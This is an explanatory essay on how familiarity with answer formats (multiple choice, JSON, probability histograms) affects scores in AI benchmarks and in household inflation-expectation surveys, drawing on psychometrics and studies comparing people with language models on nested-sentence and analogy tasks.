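# Does practice on unusual answer formats change what AI evaluations measure?

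## What it means for a score to reflect familiarity with the format

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system, usually a language model, can do. Every evaluation has an answer format, the form a response must take, such as a letter, a percentage or a block of text that a program can read. Respondents differ in how well they can already use a given format, regardless of what they know about the subject. This skill is format familiarity, and a respondent with little of it can score low despite knowing the subject. Examiners and survey researchers studied this problem in people decades before anyone looked for it in language models.

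When the question "How long is the Danube?" is asked in free text, the respondent writes a number, perhaps with a unit, and a person or program must decide whether "just under 3,000" is close enough to the correct answer of about 2,850 kilometres. The multiple-choice version lists four lengths labelled A to D. The respondent must compare them and reply with a label instead of a length, and someone who has never heard of the Danube still has one chance in four of guessing correctly. Some evaluators avoid the letters by using cloze scoring. They leave out the list of options, compute the probability the language model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question, and take the most probable option as the model's answer.

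In a third version, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that the Danube is longer than 2,500 kilometres. A verbalized confidence is a number like this that a language model writes out as text. Answering well takes calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the statements are true. For example, about four in five of the statements a respondent rates at 80 percent should be true. Someone who knows rivers well can still be poorly calibrated if they write 100 whenever they feel fairly sure.

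The histogram version takes the most work. It lists ranges (under 1,500 kilometres, 1,500 to 2,000, and so on) and asks the respondent to divide 100 percent among them. If the quantity is a future one, such as next year's inflation, the answer is a histogram forecast. The respondent has to turn a vague sense of the length into shares, leave something for the less likely ranges and make the column add up to 100, which are all skills separate from knowing geography. Survey respondents who are new to the task do it worse than returning ones, and skill with numbers matters too. Comerford, in *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Expectations*, used numeracy data and coherence tests on 117,000 respondents to an American household survey, and found reporting bias and selective nonresponse in the histogram answers about inflation, but neither problem with a simple verbal question in the same survey.

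Many AI tests use answer formats that themselves take some skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Of these, 40.0 percent used multiple choice for at least some items, and 21.1 percent used structured formats such as JSON, a notation of named fields that programs can read.

### The construct and what else enters the score

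A test's construct is the ability or belief its makers want to measure. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a test can miss its construct. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or too broad, so that scores also vary with other abilities, habits of responding or a readiness to guess. Messick calls this extra variation construct-irrelevant variance and defines it as reliable, meaning that it recurs from one testing to the next. For example, a model that breaks JSON syntax on the first question will tend to break it on later ones, so a longer test does not average the effect away.

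Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a history test with dense prose penalises poor readers, while irrelevant easiness makes them too high. Messick's examples of irrelevant easiness include clues in an item's format and a sight-reading exercise that uses music the performer has already practised. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate test questions on scales of ability and knowledge, and treat three "extraneous" features separately: how unusual a question is, how much material it contains, and how hard its answer is to guess. For instance, an item with ten easy additions that must all be right is harder than an item with one, but it doesn't require better arithmetic.

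Whether a skill is irrelevant to a score depends on the purpose of the test. Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious" and gave the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, a company that plans to feed a model's JSON answers into its billing software has good reason to count a missing bracket as a failure, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model can do algebra does not.

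### How people and models get practice

Practice is exposure to a format before the scored test. For a person, it may be a sheet of sample items or an earlier round of the same survey. Powers (1986), in *Relationships of Test Item Characteristics to Test Preparation/Test Practice Effects*, gathered ten studies of people preparing for tests and found that the effects of preparation were strongly related to the item format and to the length and complexity of the directions. If this carries over to machines, practice may affect scores most on formats with long instructions.

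A language model can get practice in its prompt or in its training. A few-shot prompt shows the model a few solved examples before the question, without changing its internal parameters, while a zero-shot prompt shows none. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Base models have had the least practice, because their developers have trained them only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. A base model given only a question may well continue with another question, as if writing a list of them. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, argue that such models score below their real level for this reason, and their correction starts with a single solved example to convey the format. Their term "task familiarity" is broader than format familiarity, since it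 also covers familiarity with the kind of problem.

Direct evaluation means testing a model as released, with no added training. In the alternative, train-before-test, evaluators first give every model the same task-relevant training.

### A simple model of the score

A small formula shows how far the format can mislead. Let *a* be ability, the share of questions that a respondent gets right when the format is no obstacle. Let *f* be the chance of using the format correctly on any one question, and *g* the chance of being right by a guess. Then

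score = f·a + (1 − f)·g

With four options per question, g is 0.25. Suppose model A knows the subject better but often mishandles the format, so it scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.58. Model B knows less about the subject but has few problems with the format. Practice then brings f to 0.98 for both models.

| | Ability (a) | f before practice | Score before | f after practice | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
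| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The order reverses, although neither model has learned anything about the subject. Subtracting g from both sides gives score − g = f·(a − g), which implies that A overtakes an unpractised B once A's f passes about 0.78. The equation also shows that different combinations of ability and f can produce the same score. A score of 0.58 fits equally well with an ability of 0.80 and f at 0.60, an ability of 0.69 and f at 0.75, or an ability of 0.58 and perfect use of the format.

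The usual correction for guessing does not help here, because it removes g but leaves f in place. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a comparison of multilingual training data, uses the standard form, which subtracts the guessing rate g from the raw score and divides the result by 1 − g. Before practice, the corrected scores are 0.44 for A and 0.57 for B, still in the wrong order. With perfect use of the format, they would have been 0.73 and 0.60.

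At the extreme, f is zero. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that four models solved between 77 and 85 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but produced valid JSON for none of them. A program that accepts only JSON would have given all four a score of zero. However, the prompts in that condition gave no guidance on formatting, so the zero reflects the prompts as much as the models, and f always describes a model together with its instructions.

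The formula assumes that a bungled answer is a random guess and that f is the same for easy and hard questions. Real tests often break these assumptions. With JSON, a scoring program usually marks an unreadable answer wrong, so g is zero. With letters, a model that mishandles the format may favour one position in the list, and its score then depends on where the test's author put the right answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) counts such positional biases among the threats to psychological measurement with language models. If format errors fall mainly on questions that the model would have missed anyway, the loss is smaller than the formula predicts.

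It also assumes that putting an answer in the correct format doesn't make the answer worse. But Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that merely asking for a format such as JSON lowered the accuracy of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most recent closed-weight models lost little or no accuracy. When accuracy drops in this way, the format reduces *a* itself.

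The assumption most open to doubt is that a is the same in every format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested a similar assumption in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They tracked 230 simple facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, across 105 training stages of an open model, OLMo-3-7B, and asked for each fact in six formats, including fill-in-the-blank, open question, multiple choice and true-or-false. If the model kept the facts in one common store, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in every other format in which it was already competent. In 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable fact-and-format pairs, the fact had not become retrievable by the expected stage. The model counted as competent in a format if it could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts, which is a low bar, so some of these failures may still be due to poor use of the format.

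A second analysis by Elhelo and colleagues, which does not depend on that bar, splits the log probability of a right answer into the sum of one part for the fact and one for the format. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the split has much the same form as f·a. The split did not fit at any stage of training, and in the finished model the interaction between fact and format explained 23 percent of the variance. A single f and a single a are therefore averages over rather uneven values. Practice in a new format may even partly consist of learning to retrieve each fact again in that format.

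### Rival explanations of a gain after practice

In the invented example, practice raised only f. With a real model, nobody can observe f directly, and a higher score after practice has at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What practice changed | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the format | The chance of using the format correctly (f) | The gain carries over to other subjects in the same format |
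| Learning the subject | Ability (a) | Scores rise in other formats too |
| Contamination | Recall of particular questions or answers | The gain shrinks on newly written questions |
| Scorer artifact | Whether the scoring program can read the answers | A careful human reader finds no gain |
| Extra effort or attention | The work that goes into each answer | More time or longer reasoning gives the same gain without practice |

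The first two rows have a precedent in the dispute over coaching for American college admission tests. In *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy*, Messick (1981) separated three outcomes of coaching. It may improve the ability itself. It may make people more familiar with item types, guessing and pacing, so that their scores rise and become more accurate. Or it may teach answer-selection tricks, which push scores above what the ability warrants. In the formula, familiarity raises f, and a trick such as picking the longest option raises g. People learn both from the format, but only the rise in f brings the score closer to the construct.

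Contamination is the presence of a test's own questions or answers in a model's training data, and researchers agree that it spoils the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish it from training on the test task, which means using knowledge about the kind of task in a test to train a model, without using the test's own questions. For example, a developer might mix question-and-answer templates into the training text, or choose the training data according to how well trial models do on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard the practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable. It still confounds comparisons between models, because developers do it to different degrees, and a model trained on thousands of lettered questions will already be familiar with the format of the next one.

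Researchers use "contamination" in different senses. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) apply the term to training data that contain examples of a task, even if the test's own items are absent. They reason that a model trained on such data is no longer a true zero-shot or few-shot case. *From Prompts to Constructs* goes further and counts the mere presence of a benchmark's format in the training data as contamination. Here it is more useful to limit the term to training on the test's own items, because memorised items should help with those items alone, while skill in a format should help with any new question in the same form. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) recommends giving systems that were not built for a task several trials, so that they can learn what the task is, and drawing the items at random, so that rote learning does not help.

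A scorer artifact is a score difference caused by the program that reads or grades the answers, rather than by the answers themselves. For example, if the program checks only whether a reply starts with the correct capital letter, a model that writes "The answer is C" gets no credit. After a few examples lead it to write "C", its score rises even though it chose the same answer. A second language model used to extract the answers can also introduce errors, which is why Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to validate such extractors.

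Extra effort is the hardest of the five to rule out. Solved examples in a prompt often contain worked steps, and a model that imitates them writes out more reasoning before it answers, which can raise the score in any format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost to format requests without giving the models any practice in the format. They either had the models answer freely and convert the answer in a second pass, or allowed extended reasoning before the reply.

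## Households that learn to fill in inflation histograms

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE) has given households large-scale practice with the histogram format since June 2013. Armantier, Topa and colleagues (2017), in *An overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations*, describe it as a monthly online survey of a rotating panel of household heads. Each household answers for up to twelve months in a row, and about 150 newcomers join a sample of roughly 1,300 every month. Because the questions stay the same, economists can compare a household's first histogram with its twelfth. Survey researchers use the term panel conditioning for changes in answers that come from having taken the survey before. Kim and Binder (2023), in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, found that these changes are large for inflation.

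Respondents answer the inflation question in two formats. They first say whether they expect inflation or deflation (falling prices) over the next twelve months and give their best guess of the rate, called the point forecast. Then they fill in a histogram, dividing 100 percent among ten ranges, or bins. Five bins cover inflation (0 to 2 percent, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 12, and 12 or more), and the other five cover deflation in the same steps. The questionnaire, which Kim and Binder reprint in an appendix, includes the warning that this question "may take a little more effort". If the shares do not add up to 100, the respondent sees the total and an error message.

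### Twelve rounds with the same people

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Mitchell, Shiroff and Braitsch, 2024) covers the answers from June 2013 to December 2022. Its main results use 71,628 responses from the 5,969 households that completed all twelve rounds, so every round contains the same people. Dropouts are excluded because they differ from those who stay. In the full sample, 69 percent of first-round respondents did well on the survey's numeracy questions, against 74 percent of those in the twelfth round, and the share aged over 60 rose from 30 to 38 percent. Anyone who simply compared newcomers with veterans in that sample would mistake the effects of these differences for effects of practice.

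This choice limits the results to people patient enough to finish. To check whether that matters, Kim and Binder looked at respondents who answered fewer than six times and found similar changes.

Mitchell and colleagues list six features of the answers that change with experience:

| Feature | Change over the twelve rounds |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | Falls by about 2 percentage points |
| Uncertainty expressed in the histogram | Falls steadily |
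| Rounding to multiples of 5 | Falls for point forecasts, rises for histograms |
| Number of bins used | More households use only one or two |
| Shape of the histogram | Somewhat more histograms have a single peak |
| Agreement between the two answers | More point forecasts fit the range that the histogram implies |

The last two rows look most like growing skill with the format. A histogram with peaks at 0 to 2 percent and 8 to 12 percent, and little in between, is an odd way to describe a belief about inflation. Households don't need to know the inflation rate to avoid such a histogram, or understand economics to give two answers that agree. In the full sample, including dropouts, the share of households whose one-year answers agreed rose from 50 percent in the first round to 69 percent in the twelfth.

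However, agreement can improve without any change in the histogram. Kim and Binder found that the average point forecast fell by 2.6 percentage points over twelve rounds, while the average histogram mean fell by only about half a point. A household might first guess 20 percent but put most of its histogram between 2 and 8 percent. If it later guesses 5 percent and fills in the bins exactly as before, its answers agree. Much of the gain in agreement may have come from point forecasts moving towards the histograms.

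Experienced households rounded more, even though practice might be expected to produce finer shares, such as 12 or 37 percent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these households have become more aware of what they do not know, and round because they are unsure what probabilities to give. Part of the increase may instead come from how rounding is counted. They count a histogram as rounded only if every bin holds a multiple of 5. A household that puts all 100 percent in one bin always meets this rule, and a household that uses two bins has only one number to round, because the other follows from it. Rounding would therefore rise as households use fewer bins, whatever they think about their own uncertainty.

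### Scoring a histogram

To judge whether the histograms became more accurate, Mitchell and colleagues use the ranked probability score. It compares running totals. Let P₁ be the probability in the lowest bin, P₂ the probability in the lowest two bins together, and so on up the scale. Let Dₖ be 1 if the true outcome fell in bin k or a lower one, and 0 otherwise. Then

score = Σₖ (Pₖ − Dₖ)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and higher scores are worse. Suppose a forecast over three bins is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the outcome falls in the middle bin. The running totals of the forecast are 0.2, 0.7 and 1, and those of the outcome are 0, 1 and 1. The score is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.13. A forecast of (0.5, 0, 0.5) has running totals of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so it scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

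The running totals penalize distant misses more than near ones. With three bins, a household that puts all its probability in the lowest bin scores 1 if the outcome is in the middle bin and 2 if it is in the top bin. With ten bins, the worst possible score is 9.

A related measure, Σₖ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ), captures uncertainty. It is the score a respondent should expect if their own probabilities are right, and it equals 0.37 for the first forecast above and 0.50 for the second. It is zero whenever a household puts everything in one bin, even the wrong one, so a fall in uncertainty can reflect false confidence. Here the narrower histograms were apparently an improvement, because Mitchell and colleagues reported in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2026 that experienced households were still underconfident on average.

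### Which forecasts improved

Mitchell and colleagues averaged the one-year point forecasts of all households in the same round of participation, about fifty households a month, and compared the average with actual inflation a year later. The root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss that gives large misses extra weight, was 2.23 percentage points for twelfth-round households and 2.41 for the professional economists in the Blue Chip survey. Households had matched the professionals' accuracy by their sixth round.

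This comparison makes individual households look more accurate than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The period also includes the surge in inflation after the pandemic. Households usually expect more inflation than occurs, which would have made their forecasts more accurate in 2021.

Individual households also improved a great deal, at least when they gave a single number. Kim and Binder, whose data end in October 2020, found that the average error was 2.0 percentage points smaller in the second round than in the first, and 4.3 points smaller in the twelfth.

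Averaged over households, the one-year histograms became more accurate, but the gain was much clearer in the years before the pandemic than in the whole sample. For individual households, Mitchell and colleagues found no clear gain in the one-year histograms over the whole period, although the three-year histograms improved. In the sample that stops at the end of 2019, however, one-year scores were better by 0.03 in the twelfth round, on a scale that runs to 9, and three-year scores had hardly changed.

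So practice helped least with the histogram, the format that looks hardest. Kim and Binder offer a plausible reason: newcomers already get guidance from the bins. The narrow bins lie around zero, and a respondent may infer that sensible answers belong there. The point forecast question offers no similar guidance. Almost a third of first-time respondents gave a forecast above 12 percent or below -12 percent, and over half gave one above 4 percent or below -4 percent. Giving a single percentage is also an answer format, and some newcomers evidently found it difficult.

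Mitchell and colleagues found that nearly all of the improvement in the averaged point forecasts came from a smaller bias. Experienced households guessed lower, which brought them closer to the truth while inflation was low but helped less once it surged. Any influence that pushed guesses down would have improved accuracy before 2020, so the improvement alone cannot show what the households had learned.

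### Learning about inflation or learning to answer

Kim and Binder think that the survey draws people's attention to inflation. After the first round, respondents may look up official figures, notice news reports or talk to acquaintances before the next one. If so, they are learning about inflation itself, which is one of the rival explanations for any gain after practice.

Kim and Binder also discuss an alternative they call reporting error, which is the same idea as format familiarity. On this account, taking the survey doesn't change people's beliefs about inflation. New respondents express their beliefs badly and get better at it with practice. In symbols, the reported figure is r = π + ε, where π is what the person believes and ε is the error.

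This explanation requires errors that are positive on average, since reported expectations fall with practice. Kim and Binder suggest a lognormal error, whose logarithm has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average error is then exp(σ²/2). If practice cuts σ from 1.5 to 1.0, the average error falls from 3.1 to 1.6 percentage points. The average answer drops by about one and a half points even if nobody's expectation of inflation has changed.

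Comparing answers in the same format on different subjects can help tell the accounts apart. The SCE also asks for percentage forecasts of the respondent's own earnings and household income, which people presumably know well. Over twelve rounds, Kim and Binder found falls of 0.8 points for earnings and 1.4 points for household income, against 2.6 for inflation. After they adjusted for the different scales, the effect for inflation was still more than 50 percent larger. Skill in writing down percentages should help with all three, so this result favours learning about inflation. It is not decisive, because people may make few reporting errors about their own pay even on the first attempt.

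European data show the same contrast. *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area* (Gautier and Montornès, 2025) analysed more than 950,000 responses to the European Central Bank's version of the survey, which people can take up to 24 times. One-year inflation expectations were about 2 points lower after a year of participation. Expectations for unemployment and economic growth also shifted, but those for the household's own income and consumption did not change significantly.

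Changes in the economy provide another test of whether repeat respondents learn about inflation or only make fewer reporting errors. The University of Michigan's consumer survey interviews people at most twice, six months apart. Kim and Binder found that second-time answers were on average 0.3 points lower than first-time answers, but the gap varied with economic conditions. In 1982, when inflation was falling fast, repeat respondents expected inflation to be 0.82 points lower than first-time respondents did. In 2021, when inflation was climbing, they expected it to be 0.37 points higher. If practice only reduced an upward error, it should not have raised anyone's forecast. This reversal is the strongest evidence that respondents learned something about inflation, because reporting errors could explain it only if they depended on economic conditions.

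Other findings fit both accounts. In the euro area, most of the average fall came from households that started above 10 percent, while those that started at 4 percent or below tended to move up. Learning would produce this pattern, but so would careless mistakes in the first answer that people did not repeat. Gautier and Montornès also found almost no effect among attentive households, which they define as those whose first report of current inflation was within 2 points of the official rate. But that report is also a percentage typed into a survey, so a person who follows prices closely but handles percentages badly would count as inattentive.

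One comparison of the histograms supports the opposite conclusion. From the second round on, the SCE also asks for a histogram of national house prices, with the same cut-offs as the inflation bins. A common measure of a histogram's width is its interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the probability. Kim and Binder report round-by-round changes in this range, and their figures imply that it shrank by 1.3 points for both inflation and house prices between the second and twelfth rounds. We would expect equal narrowing if people were changing how they use the bins. But respondents answered questions on both subjects every month, so they may have learned about both.

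Respondents may also have grown bored. In the euro area, expectations fell by 2 points but the average forecast error fell by only about 1, so Gautier and Montornès conclude that better forecasting accounts for only about half of the change. Experienced respondents were more likely to answer that prices would stay the same, and they used fewer bins, both of which save effort. The American households that came to use one or two bins and round numbers may also have been saving effort, since a tired respondent can fill in the same histogram as a confident one.

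The panel data can therefore separate practice from selective dropout, and they make it unlikely that format familiarity alone explains the effect. They cannot show how much of the remaining effect comes from knowledge, skill with the format or fatigue. Separating these would require a record of what respondents did between rounds, which Kim and Binder recommend collecting, or a group that had practised histograms on an unrelated subject before its first inflation question.

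This uncertainty affects which answers best measure what the public believes. The twelfth answer is better if newcomers mainly misreport their beliefs, but the first is better if the survey teaches people about inflation, because most of the public has never taken it. Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2025), in *What's happening with inflation expectations?*, take the second view and argue that only first-time answers should count. Their corrected series put expected inflation at around 5 to 6 percent in spring 2025, well above the New York Fed's published figure. But they also replaced medians with means and histograms with point forecasts, so the gap does not measure the effect of practice alone.

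### What the bins do by themselves

Gorodnichenko and Coibion distrust the histogram because they think the bins influence the answers. Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, tested this by asking the same American households for their inflation forecast in several formats in November 2020. One format used the SCE's ten bins. In another, respondents chose their own low, medium and high scenarios and gave each a probability. After an adjustment for outliers, expected inflation averaged 2.5 percent with bins, 4.1 percent with scenarios and 3.6 percent with a simple point forecast.

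The same person often reported incompatible beliefs in the two formats. On average, the two ranges of outcomes that a respondent treated as possible overlapped by only 35 percent. About 29 percent of respondents put some probability in all ten bins, including the one for deflation of more than 12 percent, which the United States last saw in 1921. Taken together, the bin answers implied that the chance of deflation was as high as 33.5 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for scenarios. Boctor and colleagues suspect that some people feel obliged to put something in a bin merely because it is there. Scenarios had problems too, as about a quarter of respondents effectively gave a single value.

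*A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations* (Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann, 2025), a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, compared the bins with a method in which respondents state no probabilities. Respondents name the lowest and highest inflation they think possible, then repeatedly choose which of two ranges is more likely. The program moves the dividing line after each choice until the two ranges seem about equally likely to the respondent. Further choices split each range in the same way.

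In an American survey of about 4,000 people, Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues assigned the two methods at random. Respondents who filled in bins gave deflation an average probability of 17 percent, compared with 4 percent under the choice method. Respondents then saw the chance of deflation implied by their own answers, without being told where the figure came from. Among those who had used bins, 42 percent said it should be lower, so many of them had evidently entered probabilities they did not believe.

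Surveys cannot show which format is closer to the truth, because nobody can observe a respondent's real belief. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment that did not mention inflation. Participants drew 20 numbers, some positive and some negative, from a set of 100, and then described what they expected from another draw. They all had the same kind of evidence, and the experimenters knew the right answer. The true chance of a negative number was 21 percent in one version and 26 percent in the other. People who answered with bins overestimated it by 11 percentage points in both versions. Those who used the choice method underestimated it by 3 and 10 points, because they were reluctant to name a negative number as their minimum.

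This experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the format than any of the household panels, because knowledge of the economy could not help anyone. But it did not test whether practice would shrink the 11-point error. The SCE provides only a hint that it might, because a household that has come to use one or two bins no longer puts a little probability in all ten.

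## Grammar and analogy tests where people had practice and models had none

Comparisons between people and language models have often been uneven because researchers trained the people on the task and gave the models no preparation. One well-documented case involves nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". Here "are" belongs to "keys" and "holds" belongs to "man", so a reader must keep track of a plural and a singular subject at once. Many linguists regard such nesting, called recursion, as a hallmark of human language.

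### Nested sentences with and without examples

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested 61 Italian psychology students. The students read sentences one word at a time, at half a second per word, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Each of the two sessions contained 270 sentences and began with 40 training trials that used a different vocabulary. After every trial, the students saw on the screen whether they had been right.

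The study tested a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, which had been trained only to predict the next word in Italian text. It received no instructions, examples or feedback. The researchers gave it each sentence up to the verb and compared the probabilities it assigned to the verb's singular and plural forms. On the inner verb of the hardest sentences, it assigned the wrong form a higher probability more than half the time. The students scored above chance on these verbs, but only marginally (p = 0.028).

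A follow-up study, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021), used English sentences to test four sizes of GPT-2, an early model built on the transformer, the design most current language models use. When the inner subject was next to its verb, as in "The keys that the man holds are", the largest GPT-2 made almost no errors. When three words such as "near the cabinets" separated that subject from its verb, all four models scored below chance in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The study tested no people, and the contrast with humans in its title comes from the Italian students, who had worked in another language and after training.

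Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, objected in 2022 that the people and the models had not taken the same test. He tested 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that with two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost all the nested structures. The two-example prompt still contained less information than the instructions the human participants had received. Eight examples improved both versions significantly.

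Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that the students seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after the training block. Their average score therefore partly reflected what they learned during the experiment. In the original comparison, the people had practised but the models hadn't, and the human lead disappeared once the models were also given a few examples.

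The prompt may not explain all of the improvement, because Chinchilla was also newer and larger than GPT-2. But size alone was apparently not enough, since Millière notes that GPT-3, which is far larger than GPT-2, also failed to beat chance in the same condition. The gain from two examples to eight is clearer evidence that the prompt matters, because it occurred within the same models.

The examples may have shown the models what kind of text to expect. Nested sentences are rare in ordinary writing, so a model given one without examples may reasonably favour a simpler reading. Two example sentences can hardly teach English grammar, so the models must already have had most of that ability. They also did not need to learn how to answer, because the researchers read the verb probabilities directly. The missing practice may therefore have concerned the task more than the answer format itself.

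### Easy and demanding ways of asking

Child psychologists have long faced a similar problem. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss their knowledge. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability under study. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the term and predicted that demanding tests would hide more of what weaker models can do, just as they hide more of what younger children know.

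Hu and Frank tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each of four abilities, they compared a demanding format with an easier one.

| Ability | Demanding format | Easier format | Did the gap depend on model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies between digit patterns | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of set answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
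| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | No significant effect |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

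For three of the abilities, they measured the gap between formats in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is accuracy. In an invented example, a small model that scores 80 percent in the easy format and 50 percent in the demanding one has a gap of ln 4 − ln 1 ≈ 1.39. A large model that scores 95 and 90 percent has a gap of ln 19 − ln 9 ≈ 0.75. For word prediction, they used the difference in the log probability of the correct word.

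The statistical test asks whether the gap changes with size. In simplified form, the model is

log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁·size + b₂·format + b₃·size·format

where format is 1 for the easy version and 0 for the demanding one. The gap at a given size is then b₂ + b₃·size. The last coefficient, b₃, is the interaction. If it were zero, every model would lose the same amount to the demanding format. A negative value means that larger models lose less, which is the pattern that Hu and Frank predicted and found for three abilities out of four. On trick questions the gap tended to shrink with size too, but the interaction was not statistically significant. In the Pythia family of models, the gap stayed fairly flat across sizes.

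A second experiment tested a single model, OLMo 7B, at ten checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). It covered only analogies and word prediction, because even the finished model did poorly in the demanding formats for the other two abilities. Both abilities appeared earlier in training with the easy format, and the interaction was significant (p = 0.008 for analogies and p < 0.0001 for word prediction). The stage at which a model seems to acquire an ability therefore depends partly on the test format.

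The strength of the evidence varies by ability. In the analogy test, a model with no analogy ability can still guess the right answer from a set, but it will almost never write the right digits by luck. It would therefore show a large gap between the two formats without having any hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gives 50 percent in both formats, but its result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance.

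Word prediction gives the clearest result and comes closest to comparing a practised format with an unpractised one. Base models spend their whole training predicting the next word, whereas explicit questions about the next word are rare in ordinary text. Hu and Frank judged a format's demands to be low if it matched the training objective or narrowed the possible answers. Practice could plausibly remove the disadvantage of an unfamiliar question, but they did not test this and left the effect of examples in the prompt to later work.

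Choosing an answer is not always easier than writing one. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models did better when they wrote their own answers, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately deceptive. Lettered options aren't always easier either, because they bring difficulties of their own.

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a demand. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses puzzles in which ABC becomes ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied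 that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

People must also keep count, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet, so the same instructions may place different demands on people and models. If Webb and colleagues' explanation is right, models' scores should recover when a tool does the counting, but if models lack analogical ability, they should keep failing. Giving models more practice with shuffled alphabets would be a weaker test of the two explanations, because it might improve both counting and reasoning.

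### Newer models on difficult sentences

Stronger models now do well on some nested sentences without having seen examples of the structure. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested 31 models and recruited people online. For example, they gave the sentence "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" and asked whom the student liked.

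Amouyal and colleagues limited practice for both people and models. Each person completed two practice items and then answered one question about one test sentence, so nobody could improve during the experiment. The models were given a few solved examples, none of which contained the structures under test. Both groups could learn how to answer without practicing the difficult grammar. People answered 32.3 percent of the questions about doubly nested sentences correctly, compared with 98 percent for GPT-5.

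Even with equal practice, people and models were tested under different conditions. People saw each word for 400 milliseconds, could not look back, and were marked wrong if they took more than five seconds to answer. The models had the whole sentence available throughout. The 66-point difference therefore reflects memory and time limits as well as grammar.

GPT-5 did much worse on another kind of sentence, the garden-path sentence, which first invites a wrong reading. An example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". GPT-5 scored 46.8 percent when it did little reasoning before answering, and people scored 25.8 percent. More reasoning, with no added practice, raised GPT-5's scores by 29 to 55 points, depending on the type of garden path, so unfamiliarity with the format is a poor explanation for the errors that disappeared.

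People's trouble with nested sentences appears to come from limited working memory rather than from their knowledge of grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) denies that current models show a similar split between knowledge and performance, on the grounds that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change their answers. But Amouyal and colleagues found that reasoning before answering improved the Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters by 35 and 33 points on doubly nested sentences. It made the smallest Qwen model 27 points worse, so the extra computation does not help every model.

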